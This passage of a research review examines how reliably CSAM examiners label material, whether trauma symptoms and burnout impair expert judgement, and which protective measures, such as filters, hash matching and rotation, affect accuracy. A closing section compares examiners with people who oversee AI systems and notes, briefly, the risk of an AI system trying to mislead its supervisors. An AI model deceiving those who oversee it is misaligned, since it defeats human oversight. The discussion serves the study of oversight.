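They mentioned whether a picture belonged to a known series even more often, 22 times. Dutch case law allows police to treat a whole series as CSAM if part of it clearly is, so a rater who recognised the series could correctly label a picture illegal even if it looked harmless to a colleague. In the second British study, an analyst explained that each image had to be judged on its own, even if it came from a set the analyst knew to be indecent. Two examiners in different countries could therefore label the same file differently and both be correct. The written categories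 also leave some room for interpretation within one country, as the British analysts disagreed about exactly where Category A begins.

Examiners can also agree about what a picture probably shows and still label it differently. If two examiners both think there is a 70% chance that a person is under 18, but one needs to be 60% sure before calling the image illegal and the other 90%, they will disagree. Both the Dutch raters and the British analysts said they chose the less serious label when in doubt, partly because they might have to defend the decision in court. One of the police employees in the first British study, however, worried about doing children a "disservice" by leaving out borderline images, and thought she might have classified them differently on another day.

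Some disagreements are slips. One of the specialist analysts put an image in Category C, the least serious, while the other four put it in Category A. Kloess and colleagues re-examined the image and concluded that this was probably a coding error. Dutch interviewees also described people clicking on the wrong picture or pressing a key while distracted. Haste is another likely cause. "I reviewed 120,000 images yesterday," one of the Dutch raters said. "I probably missed something, but it's unavoidable." In an eight-hour day, that is about four images per second. This is about as close as the literature comes to a first-hand report of a specific oversight, since none of the interviewees in the earlier studies of coping admitted to one.

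### What mistakes cost, and what extra reviewers buy

A false positive is a lawful image that an examiner labels as CSAM. In a criminal case, it could count against an innocent person or add to a guilty person's sentence. If it is in a hash database, many companies could block the image and report the people who shared it, without anyone checking the image again.

A false negative is an illegal image that an examiner fails to identify as illegal. The image can continue to circulate, and if the abuse is ongoing, police may lose a chance to find the child. False negatives are also harder to discover than false positives, because someone wrongly accused has good reason to challenge the label, but nobody is likely to do so for an unidentified child in a file marked "other".

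Requiring several reviewers to agree reduces false positives, but it can increase false negatives. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 2% of lawful files and misses 10% of illegal ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If two must agree before a file counts as CSAM, they will wrongly flag 0.04% of lawful files and miss 19% of illegal ones. If three must agree, the figures are 0.0008% and 27%. Real reviewers tend to find the same files difficult, so a third person would change both figures less than in this example. Some organisations keep disputed files in a queue for further votes, so images that a reviewer missed can still be identified.

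In the non-blind phase of the Dutch experiment, all three reviewers agreed on 1,257 of 1,373 files, and at least one differed on the other 8.4%. Rottier and colleagues discuss this 8% as a possible false positive rate, but a disputed file may still be unlawful, because the dissenting reviewer may be wrong. The two experimental raters already disagreed with each other on 2.9% of files, so including the first reviewer's vote revealed disagreement on only another 5.5%. Blind voting would probably reveal more disagreement. In the blind phase, the two raters disagreed on 10.6% of files, so all three reviewers can have agreed on at most 89.4%.

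Adding a third reviewer exposes another person to each file. Verifying 10,000 files takes 30,000 viewings with three reviewers and 20,000 with two. All 14 interviewees raised the psychological strain of this extra viewing, especially when the classification is obvious, and one said it was a reason their organisation had gone from three reviewers to two. For the future, seven favoured two reviewers and seven favoured three.

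Rottier and colleagues propose using two reviewers for clear cases and adding a third only for files that somebody flags as uncertain. If two blind reviewers disagreed as often as the Dutch raters did, and a third viewed only the files they disagreed on, 10,000 files would take about 21,060 viewings, 30% fewer than with triple verification. However, this would miss cases in which the first two agree but a third would not. That risk might be reasonable for a list used to remove material from websites, but much less so for evidence at a trial.

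### Nobody measured the raters' stress

None of the three studies of agreement measured the raters' STS, burnout or general distress, and Concentrix reports no such measure for its moderators. The police employees in the first British study had monthly sessions with a psychologist and counsellor, but these were for support and produced no scores to compare with their labels. Kloess and colleagues suggest that emotional reactions and resilience could affect examiners' decisions, particularly at times of stress, but they had no data to test this.

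So neither the disagreements nor the high kappas show whether distress impairs judgement. In the first British study, one coder had an average kappa of 0.48 with the other four, while another averaged 0.64. The first may have been more distressed, less experienced or more cautious. Giving the coders a distress questionnaire would not have settled this, because with five people a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The Dutch experiment compared only two raters, too few to test for a correlation.

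The raters may also have been coping better than most examiners. The Dutch police selected their raters, the British specialists were five volunteers from a unit of 10 to 12, and the four police employees had answered a request for help with the research. An examiner struggling with the material would have had good reason not to volunteer to look at more of it, as would a manager not to choose them.

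## Do trauma symptoms and burnout impair expert judgement in comparable jobs?

In other professions, people with more trauma symptoms or burnout tend to do slightly worse work. The average correlation is around −0.2, and on some tasks researchers have found no relationship. The evidence closest to CSAM work comes from child protection workers and social workers. Those with more trauma symptoms sometimes rated risk lower. An examiner who erred in the same direction would miss illegal material rather than wrongly flag lawful files.

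### Child protection workers

Like examiners, child protection workers often have to decide on incomplete evidence whether an adult has harmed a child. Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues (2010), in *The influence of clinicians' previous trauma exposure on their assessment*, studied 96 of these workers from 12 offices. Each worker did two 15-minute interviews with actors playing mothers. In one case, a daycare provider had seen welts on an infant, and in the other, a school had passed on an older child's report of physical abuse. Some of the mothers were confrontational. After each interview, the worker filled in risk assessment forms that were already standard for the job in Ontario.

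Before the interviews, the workers completed the Impact of Event Scale–Revised, a questionnaire that measures PTSS in response to a particular event. Thirty of them scored in the high or severe range, and 18 of these had scores consistent with PTSD.

*PTSD, Acute Stress, Performance and Decision-Making in Emergency Service Workers* (Regehr and LeBlanc, 2017) reviews this study and three similar ones. It reports that workers with more symptoms were less likely to judge a child at risk on one of the forms, the Ontario Safety Assessment (t = 4.12, p ≤ 0.001). That t-value corresponds to a correlation of about −0.39 if each of the 96 workers counts once, or about −0.29 if the 192 interviews count separately.

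*Assessing Children's Risk of Abuse* (Regehr, Shlonsky and colleagues, 2009), an earlier conference abstract by the same team, described the results differently, saying that symptoms were "not generally associated with perceptions of risk". The abstract gives a sample of 94 workers from nine agencies, but its percentages fit a group of 96, so it almost certainly describes the same study. Both statements can be true, because the workers completed more than one form and the relationship appeared on only one of them. That result is unlikely to be due to chance, since a p-value of 0.001 would remain significant even after a correction for 50 tests. But a real effect on judgement should probably have appeared on the other forms too.

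The result also concerns whether workers rated the risk higher or lower, not whether they rated it correctly. The researchers wrote both cases to show moderate risk, so a worker could be wrong by rating it too high or too low. Accuracy depended heavily on the form. For one of the cases, 70% of workers reached the correct rating on a form built from statistics about past cases, compared with 40% on a form built from expert consensus.

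Anxiety had the opposite relationship with the ratings. Workers who felt more anxious just after the first interview were more likely to judge the child at risk. Workers with more trauma symptoms also tended to be more anxious (r = 0.31), so lasting symptoms and momentary anxiety could push the same person's ratings in opposite directions, and a study that measured only one of them might find no effect.

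Workers who had been through more critical incidents, such as assaults or the death of a child, also chose lower risk categories, though on a different form (ρ = −0.25). They may have become hardened, or learned from experience which cases were less dangerous than they looked. Only comparing their choices with the correct answers could distinguish between these explanations.

### Social workers assessing suicide risk

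In *Suicide Risk Assessments*, Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues (2015) used the same method with 34 experienced social workers and 37 social work students. Each participant interviewed two actors, one playing a young person in crisis and the other a depressed middle-aged woman. They then decided whether each patient needed to go to hospital and rated her on three standard scales.

Participants with more trauma symptoms gave lower ratings on three of the six comparisons, with correlations of −0.24, −0.25 and −0.32. The other three correlations were −0.11, −0.11 and zero. Regehr and colleagues regard this as a replication of the child protection result, and the direction of the relationship is the same. Trauma symptoms were not significantly related to whether participants chose hospital, the decision that would matter most to a real patient. Symptoms could still have affected that decision indirectly,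 since participants who gave higher ratings on one of the suicide scales were more likely to choose hospital. A study of 71 people could easily miss an effect that small.

Regehr and colleagues found no significant relationship between burnout and the ratings. The depressed woman's score on one suicide scale correlated almost as strongly with exhaustion (−0.23) as with trauma symptoms (−0.24). Only the correlation with trauma symptoms was significant, because in a sample of 71 a correlation has to reach about 0.234. But the other five correlations with exhaustion were slightly positive, which gives little reason to suspect a hidden effect. The participants were also less exhausted than published norms, so the study was a weak test of the effects of severe burnout.

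The researchers suggest that people with more symptoms may have asked fewer questions about suicidal thoughts, missed cues or tolerated more risk. The actors revealed information only when asked, so someone who avoided a painful subject would have had less evidence of danger. An examiner already has the information in the file, but could similarly miss some of it by looking away early.

### Police, paramedics and call takers

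The other three studies that Regehr and LeBlanc review used simulated emergencies, and their results are weaker.

| Participants | Number | Task | Relationship with trauma symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection workers | 96 | Judge the risk to a child | Fewer "at risk" judgements on one form |
| Social workers and students | 71 | Judge the risk of suicide | Lower ratings on three of six comparisons; no significant relationship with the hospital decision |
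| Police recruits | 84 | Respond to a domestic dispute | None (r = 0.06 and 0.08) |
| Police communicators | 113 | Take emergency calls, then complete short tests | More errors on one test after a distressing call (r = 0.21); none on the others |
| Paramedics | 22 | Treat a patient with chest pain | Not significant, though some correlations were 0.30 or more |

Regehr and LeBlanc conclude that trauma symptoms do not directly impair tasks for which people are highly trained, but may affect assessments that need professional judgement. If they are right, examiners with STS would still grade obvious files correctly and would struggle mainly with borderline ones, which examiners already disagree about. An agency that checked only a random sample of files might miss the problem, since most of the sample would be easy to grade.

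The police recruits do not fit this explanation very well, because they were still in basic training and had been with their police service for an average of only nine weeks, which gave them little time to practise. Small samples could explain the pattern equally well. With 84 recruits, a correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true value from about −0.16 to 0.27, so the study cannot rule out a small impairment. With 22 paramedics, a correlation would have to reach about 0.42 to be significant.

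Regehr and LeBlanc both worked on all five studies, so a different team would need to repeat the child protection study before anyone could be confident that trauma symptoms lower risk ratings.

### Stress in forensic laboratories

Forensic scientists such as fingerprint examiners also compare visual evidence with a standard and may have to defend their conclusions in court. Most research on them measures how stressed they feel. Mohammed Almazrouei of the Abu Dhabi Police and colleagues surveyed 150 biologists, chemists and fingerprint examiners at one large crime laboratory. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study: Forensic Examiners are Stressed*, 36% felt strongly that they were often stressed at work. More reported high stress from managers and supervisors (25%) than from backlogs (20%) or their personal lives (11%).

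About 14% also felt strongly that police, lawyers and others appreciated conclusions more when the certainty reported was high. This perceived pressure could affect judgement even in someone with no trauma symptoms, but the survey did not measure whether it changed any conclusions.

In a smaller survey, reported in *Feeling Stress at Work?*, Almazrouei, Dror and Morgan (2021) asked 41 forensic examiners from two laboratories whether stress affected their judgements, and opinion was divided. A 2025 review, *Burnout Syndrome in forensic medicine and its association with vicarious trauma*, gives a figure of 39%, which would be 16 of the 41 examiners, for what appears to be the same survey. Because the answers are self-reports, they do not show whether anyone's judgement had changed.

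The same team later measured decisions directly in *The possible impact of stress on forensic decision-making* (2023). Almazrouei described the experiment in a podcast funded by the National Institute of Justice. Fingerprint examiners who had just answered timed maths questions with discouraging feedback identified more true matches than a control group. They were also more likely to call very difficult prints inconclusive. The experiment does not show that lasting stress is harmless, because a few minutes of pressure are very different from months of poor sleep and intrusive images.

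No published study appears to have compared forensic scientists' burnout or trauma symptoms with the accuracy of their conclusions. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* (2025) describes the literature on stress and decision-making as mixed and complex.

### Burnout and job performance

There is much more evidence on burnout across occupations. *The link between burnout and job performance* (Corbeanu et al., 2023) combined the results of 45 studies. Performance correlated at −0.17 with exhaustion, −0.16 with depersonalisation (the cynical side of burnout) and −0.23 with a sense of being ineffective.

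The last of these figures is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. People who do poor work may feel ineffective because they can see that their work is poor, so the correlation partly reflects workers' knowledge of their own performance. Exhaustion overlaps less with performance, so its correlation is a better guide to whether burnout causes poor work. But struggling at a job could also exhaust someone, and a heavy workload could again cause both.

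When workers rate their own performance, low mood could make their answers about both burnout and performance gloomier, even if their work is fine. Corbeanu and colleagues found that the link between burnout and performance did not differ significantly according to who rated the performance, which suggests that gloomy self-ratings do not explain the whole result. With objective measures alone, the average correlation between exhaustion and how well people do their core tasks is again about −0.2, but it comes from only five studies, and the results for the other two parts of burnout are inconclusive.

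Burnout's correlation with performance also varied by type of job. For exhaustion, it was −0.21 in corporate roles and −0.22 in customer-facing ones. For depersonalisation, it was −0.28 and −0.31 respectively. All four correlations are stronger than the overall averages, so those in other occupations must generally be weaker. Examiners are neither corporate nor customer-facing staff, so the averages may overstate the relationship in their work.

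### PTSD and cognitive tests

Research on PTSD usually measures memory, attention and similar abilities rather than performance at work. Scott and colleagues (2015) pooled 60 studies with 4,108 participants in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis of Neurocognitive Functioning in Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* to describe the cognitive deficits that accompany the disorder. A later review of meta-analyses on trauma and cognition by Velotti and colleagues (2026) links trauma in general to poorer attention and executive functioning (the ability to plan, switch between tasks and resist distraction). It links PTSD to further problems, including poorer memory, slower processing and weaker visuospatial skills. The last two could plausibly matter to someone searching a picture for clues.

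*Impaired episodic memory in PTSD patients*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 47 studies, makes the size of the memory impairment easiest to judge. People with PTSD scored half a standard deviation lower on memory tests than people without it, and 0.42 standard deviations lower than people without PTSD who had also been through trauma. The second comparison is more useful here because nearly all examiners have seen traumatic material, whether or not they have symptoms. It means that a randomly chosen person with PTSD would score below a randomly chosen trauma-exposed person without it about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

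With two groups of equal size, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about −0.21, similar to the figures for burnout. But far fewer than half of examiners have PTSD. If one in 20 had it, the same difference would produce a correlation of only about −0.09 across the whole workforce.

These results may also apply poorly to people with milder symptoms. NeuRA's *Executive functioning* (2021), an Australian research institute's summary of six systematic reviews, reports a medium-sized deficit in people with PTSD but no significant relationship between executive functioning and symptom severity among patients. If milder symptoms caused proportionately milder deficits, patients with the most severe symptoms should have performed worst. Patients may be too alike for this pattern to show, but the finding does not support the idea that an examiner with a few symptoms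 has a milder deficit.

Many of the people in this research were seeking treatment, and many had other mental health problems. Regehr and LeBlanc cite earlier work that found no such deficits in people with PTSD who were not patients, and note that most people with the disorder score within the normal range on cognitive tests. An examiner who is still working and has never sought treatment is probably more like the non-patients.

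### What a correlation of −0.2 would mean

Suppose an agency divides 200 examiners into the 100 with the most symptoms and the 100 with the fewest, and records who performs above the median. If the correlation between being in the high-symptom group and performing above the median is −0.2, 40 of the high-symptom group and 60 of the low-symptom group perform above the median. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for examiners.

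This standard way of presenting a correlation slightly exaggerates the gap here, because the correlations in the meta-analyses mostly come from full scores rather than from groups split in half. If symptoms and performance both follow a bell curve and the full scores correlate at −0.2, the numbers above the median will be about 44 and 56. Either way, an examiner's symptoms would be a poor predictor of that person's performance, since a correlation of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation.

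The effect on mistakes depends on how much examiners differ in accuracy. Suppose they classify 95% of files correctly on average, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. An examiner whose symptoms were one standard deviation above average would be expected to classify 94.6% correctly, making 540 mistakes in 10,000 files instead of 500. Those 40 extra mistakes could matter a great deal to the children in the files, but a supervisor would struggle to notice them without checking a very large sample.

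### How far this applies to CSAM work

Examiners do different tasks from the people in these studies, so the effect on them could be smaller or larger. The child protection workers had to manage a conversation while judging risk, and 61.5% of them had received threats at work. An examiner can usually pause, look again and compare a file with written categories, which should make it easier to compensate for tiredness or poor concentration. But the memory tests in the PTSD research mostly use neutral words or shapes, while examiners have to judge the material that may have caused their symptoms. Avoidance could therefore interfere with their work more than it does with a memory test.

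Compensating also takes effort. In their suicide study, Regehr and colleagues cite research suggesting that exhausted people who are aware enough of the problem can overcome some of its effects on their thinking. An exhausted examiner might therefore stay as accurate by working more slowly, and a study that counted only errors would not detect the slowdown. Under a strict monthly target, the same examiner might not have time to compensate.

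Team review should catch some of the extra mistakes. Suppose two people judge each file independently and a third, who is always right, settles any disagreement. If each of the first two misses 10% of illegal files and their mistakes are unrelated, the team misses 1%. If symptoms raise one person's rate to 12%, the team's rate rises to 1.2%, and if symptoms raise both people's rates to 12%, it rises to 1.44%. The benefit would be smaller in practice because reviewers tend to find the same files difficult, and smaller still if distress led everyone in a unit to underrate the same kind of image.

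Survivorship bias affects this research too. Studies of serving staff miss people who have left, so they may find a weaker relationship than studies of everyone who ever started the job would. People who were barely coping may also have declined to take part. A correlation of −0.2 could therefore be about right for examiners still at work but understate the relationship among everyone the job has affected.

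## Which protective measures work, and do they affect accuracy?

Researchers have not yet shown that any protective measure reduces distress among examiners. None of the 33 studies that Lundmark and colleagues reviewed tested an intervention. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from content moderation experiments, in which strong image filters often caused more mistakes unless people could lift the filters themselves.

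### Trials in comparable jobs

Brooks, Guruswamy and Greenberg (2026), in *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for remote workplace trauma*, looked beyond CSAM to police in general, child protection workers and others who regularly deal with traumatic material. Their March 2025 search identified 28 studies, only three of which were experiments or close to it. They found no demonstrated benefit from psychological screening, routine counselling, regular check-ups, mindfulness or resilience programmes.

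Several of these measures have hardly been studied. The conclusion about mindfulness, and most of the conclusion about counselling, comes from one survey of people who support crime victims. No study had tested psychological screening of people before they start these jobs.

The evidence against resilience programmes is stronger. Researchers randomly assigned groups of American child welfare workers to a 24-week course on recognising stress, reframing negative thoughts and drawing on social support. The course did not reduce STS or burnout. A 13-week programme for Canadian public-safety personnel seemed to reduce suicidal thoughts a year later, but the apparent improvement came from people dropping out of the study. An agency that surveys only the staff who finish a course could easily mistake the effect of dropout for improvement.

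### What agencies do

For *Practices and Policies Around Wellness*, Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2022) interviewed the commanders of 54 of the 61 ICAC task forces by telephone in late 2020. They also surveyed 155 investigators at affiliated agencies, which receive no direct federal funding for this work. Overall, 62% of respondents said their agency had an officer wellness programme. Task forces and affiliated agencies differed much more in other measures.

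| Measure | Task forces | Affiliated agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wellness programme | 67% | 60% |
| Preparation before first seeing CSAM | 85% | 48% |
| Chance to withdraw after seeing some of it | 87% | 64% |
| Daily opportunities to debrief with colleagues | 96% | 32% |
| Sessions with a mental health professional about reactions to CSAM | 56% | 19% |
| Transfer with no questions asked | 69% | 18% |
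| Part-time assignments or other police work | 67% | 17% |
| Rotation or time limits | 17% | 11% |

The true gap may be larger or smaller, because commanders described agencies they ran and nominated the investigators who received the survey. Nearly half of all respondents said that more wellness resources for people who view CSAM were a high priority.

The barrier respondents mentioned most was stigma. "No one wants to be seen as someone with mental issues," one wrote, and officers worried that their agency would judge them unfit for duty. Only about a quarter of the wellness programmes were mandatory. Some respondents wanted everyone to have to attend so that attendance wouldn't reveal who was struggling, but other leaders thought compulsory sessions would waste time and cause resentment.

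Provision also varies in Britain, where Forensic Focus' *Patchy Progress* describes uneven adoption of occupational health standards that the national police wellbeing service published in 2023. A toolkit from the Forensic Capability Network gives examples of forces offering wellbeing rooms, resilience training, breathing exercises and cold-water therapy.

### Selecting and preparing staff

Most American agencies choose examiners for their experience or willingness. Only 9% of respondents in the 2022 survey said new staff received any mental health testing or screening. Some managers use their own rules, and one preferred investigators without daughters because they "seem to last longer in the field". The later survey of 500 examiners gives little support for this preference, since having children made no significant difference to depression, anxiety or PTSS.

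Even a fairly good psychological test would reject many suitable people. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would develop severe symptoms, and a test flags 70% of them and 30% of the others. It would flag 38 people, 24 of whom would have been fine. Of the 62 who passed, six would still develop severe symptoms, so the rate would fall from 20% to about 10%. That is worthwhile if applicants are plentiful, but there is no evidence that any existing test predicts distress among examiners this well. Brooks and colleagues also cite research in which screening instruments added little or nothing to police selection in general.

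Paul Gullon-Scott, who co-wrote the 2024 survey of British digital forensic investigators, has a different objection to selecting for toughness. In *The Skills And Resilience To Do One Of The Hardest Jobs* (2026), he criticises a job advertisement from a head of forensics that asked for "resilience". He argues that asking for resilience shifts blame onto investigators who struggle and away from managers responsible for heavy workloads, tight deadlines and understaffing. The evidence on working conditions gives his argument some support, although an agency could both screen applicants and reduce workloads.

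Nobody appears to have checked whether people who pass a resilience test grade files more accurately. People who pass may be less likely to look away, but people who worry a lot may be more likely to check a doubtful file twice.

The evidence for preparation is slightly better. Agencies that prepare new staff usually discuss the effects of the work and the support available, and about half show examples of CSAM. Brooks and colleagues reported that, in the survey of 500, examiners who had been prepared had fewer symptoms, but agencies that prepare staff probably treat them better in other ways too.

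Results for training in other jobs are mixed. In one of the more encouraging studies, Brazilian professionals learned a form of therapy for sexually abused children, and their exhaustion stayed level while a comparison group's rose. The course taught job skills rather than ways to cope with the work. Practice in judging age or applying the legal categories might similarly reduce examiners' strain and mistakes, but this is untested.

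### Viewing fewer files

Hash matching saves examiners from viewing many of the same files repeatedly. Removing duplicates among the files that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025 would have cut their number by about 61%, and matching against files from earlier years would remove more. Triple verification exposes two extra people to a file when it enters the database, but if the file later turns up in 50 seizures, examiners will have viewed it three times instead of 50.

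Hash matching also gives identical files the same label, so a wrong label is repeated on every copy. Its effect on distress is unknown. The number of files people view is only weakly related to their symptoms, so halving that number may not reduce their symptoms much.

Automatic classification goes further by estimating whether a file that nobody has assessed is likely to be CSAM. A single success rate, like the 92% that a British technician gave for one AI tool, is of little use when CSAM is rare. In the Florida seizures, about 0.5% of the files were CSAM, so a program that labelled every file lawful would have been right about 99.5% of the time without finding any CSAM.

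An agency needs to know how many illegal files a classifier misses and how many lawful ones it flags. Suppose a seizure contains 10 million files, of which 50,000 are CSAM. The error rates below are invented to show the trade-off.

| Setting | CSAM found | CSAM missed | Lawful files flagged | Files to view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 95% of CSAM, flags 1% of lawful files | 47,500 | 2,500 | 99,500 | 147,000 |
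| Finds 99% of CSAM, flags 5% of lawful files | 49,500 | 500 | 497,500 | 547,000 |

Either setting spares examiners from viewing more than nine million files. Moving from 95% to 99% finds another 2,000 illegal files but requires 400,000 more viewings, or 200 for each extra illegal file found. Most of the additional files viewed would be lawful, so they would mainly take up examiners' time rather than distress them. The right setting depends on the purpose. Police who already have enough evidence to charge a suspect may accept missing some illegal files, but those searching for an unidentified child may not.

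The measured error rate also depends on whose labels count as correct. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of hate speech moderation, cites a test of an older program for detecting toxic comments. The program seemed to rank a toxic comment above a harmless one about 95% of the time, but the figure fell to 73% once researchers allowed for how inconsistently people label such comments.

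The same problem affects CSAM classification, even with much better software. The two Dutch raters disagreed on 10.6% of files when they voted blind. If a classifier disagreed with one of them on 8% of files, some of those disagreements could be the rater's mistakes. Examiners who see the software's label first may also defer to it, as they may with a colleague's vote.

### Greyscale and blurring

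Content moderation researchers have tested how filters affect moderators' emotions and accuracy. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports the most realistic experiment, in which Google's own moderators worked on real review queues. The researchers measured review quality, time per item and the moderators' emotions before and after filtering began.

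Moderators who viewed images in greyscale, with the option to switch back to colour, reported more positive emotions and still flagged the most violent images effectively. This is encouraging, but it does not show that negative emotions fell, because the questionnaire scores them separately. Blurring the whole image irritated moderators, even though they could reveal the original by moving the mouse over it.

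Later papers differ on whether blurring made the reviews less accurate. Park and colleagues write that the filters did not compromise performance. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) cites the experiment as consistent with its own finding that accuracy falls as blur increases.

Das and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person sorted nine images into sex and nudity, graphic content, safe content or "other". Some saw the images unblurred, and others saw a fixed medium or strong blur. Three more groups started with a strong blur that they could adjust. One group could reduce it with a slider, another could permanently clear small areas by clicking, and the third could clear it temporarily by hovering the mouse.

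| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Agreed they would feel emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Click | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Hover | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

The strong fixed blur gave people some relief but made them much less accurate. Hovering seemed to give as much relief without reducing accuracy, and Das and colleagues recommend it. Clicking preserved accuracy but seems to have been tiring. Completion times did not differ significantly between the designs.

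The evidence for hovering to unblur images is still limited. The percentages suggest groups of 30 people without blur and 38 with hovering, so about 12 people in the first group felt drained, compared with about seven in the second. Overall exhaustion was significantly lower with hovering, but comfort and negative emotions were not significantly different. Participants also looked at only nine images, so they had to imagine how a full day of this work would feel.

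The experiment also does not show that examiners can use interactive blurring without missing evidence. The slider group's accuracy was 4.5 percentage points lower. The difference was not statistically significant in this small study, but a drop of that size would nearly double the errors of examiners who normally classify 95% of files correctly. Das and colleagues had also removed ambiguous images, which cause most of the disagreement between examiners. Someone hovering over a few small areas could recognise the general subject but miss a clue in a corner.

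### Later experiments with filters

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) extended the research to video in *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*. They assigned 280 Mechanical Turk workers to seven equal groups. Each worker watched ten videos of car crashes with no visible injuries and answered 30 factual questions, such as what the weather was like and how many cars there were. The workers rated ten negative emotions before and after.

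| Condition | Correct answers out of 30 | Negative emotions that rose significantly, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 22.4 | 6 |
| Blur | 18.0 | 5 |
| Greyscale | 21.1 | 6 |
| Motivational text | 22.5 | 9 |
| Motivational videos | 22.9 | 6 |
| Pleasant videos in between | 21.1 | 1 |
| Cartoon filter | 13.2 | 0 |

The cartoon filter prevented any significant rise in negative emotions, but people who used it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Greyscale reduced accuracy little or not at all, but it had no visible emotional benefit, unlike at Google. The best compromise was to insert pleasant videos, such as landscapes and baby animals, between the crashes, although this takes time.

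These counts exaggerate the contrast between conditions, because the researchers tested each group's change separately. If fear rises by 0.5 points in one group and 0.4 in another, the first rise may be significant and the second not, even though the two rises are almost the same. Comparing the groups' changes directly would be a better test. Nine people who used the cartoon filter and the pleasant videos over three days reported no lasting change in their daily lives or emotions three weeks later.

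Some filters preserve more of the picture. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2023) tested five filters on 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. When an AI filter turned a photograph into a black-and-white drawing, negative feelings were 30% lower than for the original, and 104 people could still describe the image. With a full blur, negative feelings were 26% lower, but only seven people could describe the image. This part of the study used different images for different filters, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But when participants saw the same images through every filter, they also found the drawings the least disturbing.

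Describing an image is much easier than grading it. An examiner may have to decide whether someone is 16 or 19, and a drawing could remove or alter the features that decision depends on. Several participants said they would always have to look at the original eventually. They suggested using the drawing first, to prepare themselves, or for repeat viewings, which are common when examiners write up a case. Both uses would keep the evidence intact.

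Softening the material can also change how serious it seems. Park and colleagues asked 80 people to moderate hateful comments, some with the target hidden or the insults paraphrased. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, but people who saw the softened versions rated the comments as less severe. If filters have the same effect on examiners, an examiner might correctly recognise an image as illegal but put it in too low a category. The softened text did not reduce fatigue or negative emotions, although participants described it in interviews as a helpful buffer.

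### Sound, breaks and time limits

Muting a video can hide spoken clues. One American unit in the 2022 survey had a rule that staff must watch the footage and listen to the soundtrack separately, which could avoid this problem. However, this requires two passes through each video and could make it harder to connect a voice with the person speaking.

The same unit did not let people view images in the last hour before going home. They can do other work in that hour, so they lose little working time, but the rule's effect on sleep or intrusive memories is unknown. In the survey of 500, people who took breaks had only slightly less PTSS. *AURA* (2024), a paper on support for content workers, lists other measures researchers have explored, including blocking faces, slowing videos and playing Tetris straight after viewing.

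Break activities may help less than designers hope. *Awe versus aww* reports an experiment in which more than 300 experienced content moderators judged 200 invented social media posts. Adding pictures of baby animals or landscapes to their breaks did little to help. The longest-serving moderators had the strongest negative reactions, whereas in the earlier study, moderators with longer service had less STS. Lee and colleagues got better results with pleasant videos, possibly because their participants were not professional moderators.

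### Debriefing, check-ups and treatment

Formal psychological debriefing, usually a single structured session soon after a traumatic event, is the one common measure with evidence of possible harm. Brooks and colleagues describe two Dutch studies of police. In one, officers who were debriefed after attending a plane crash were no better off at eight months than those who were not, and had more symptoms of hyperarousal at 18 months. In the other, debriefed officers had more post-traumatic stress symptoms after a week but not after six months. The worst affected officers may have been more likely to attend debriefing, which could explain these results, but British clinical guidelines also advise against routine debriefing.

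Examiners can still talk about their work. In the American surveys, those with few symptoms were more likely to have "daily opportunities to debrief", meaning conversations with colleagues who do the same job. Discussing a doubtful image with a colleague could also improve the grading, provided both have already recorded their own judgement.

Regular check-ups, which British police call psychological surveillance, are meant to find people who need help. The National Police Wellbeing Service's *Psychological surveillance* describes repeated assessments that establish a person's normal state and then check for changes, with funding for up to 6,000 people in the highest-risk roles. The baseline could distinguish someone who has always been anxious from someone whom the job is making anxious.

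Brooks and colleagues found only one study of check-ups. It covered Dutch family liaison officers and showed no association between check-ups and STS, but it did not establish how many officers attended. A check-up cannot help much unless treatment follows. Check-ups also depend on honest answers, which people may not give if they fear that managers will move them to other work.

Trauma-focused psychological therapies work for many people who already have PTSD, and there is no obvious reason they would fail for examiners. But Australian investigators complained of psychologists who seemed underqualified or uncomfortable hearing about their cases. In the 2022 survey, by contrast, 32 of the 91 people who said what worked best in their wellness programme mentioned therapy or mental health services. One praised having the same doctor for five years. It is unknown whether successful treatment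 also makes examiners more accurate.

### Rotation and the loss of expertise

In the 2022 survey, 12% of respondents said their agency used rotation or time limits. Both measures are based on the assumption that harm builds up with exposure, which the surveys of examiners neither confirm nor rule out.

Rotation also exposes more people. A unit with 12 posts needs 12 examiners over 12 years if nobody leaves, and 48 if everyone moves on after three. If the risk depends mainly on a person's first months of viewing, and one in five develops severe symptoms, rotation would raise the number affected from about two to about ten. If the risk grows steadily with time, rotation would divide the same exposure among more people, and more of them might stay below the point at which they become ill. Nobody yet knows which pattern is closer to the truth.

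The harm to the work is easier to predict, because regular rotation removes expertise just as high turnover does. Letting examiners transfer out without questions or penalties avoids some of this loss, because those who are coping can stay. Part-time assignments may preserve even more expertise, since an examiner who spends half the week on fraud can still help with difficult files.

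## How well do these workers stand in for people who oversee AI systems?

Examiners resemble people who check AI output against written rules, especially when an item is disturbing and its correct label is unclear. Research on examiners is much less informative about people whom an AI system might try to mislead. Such deception is the main risk considered in some proposals for supervising very capable systems.

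### How one bad judgement could spread

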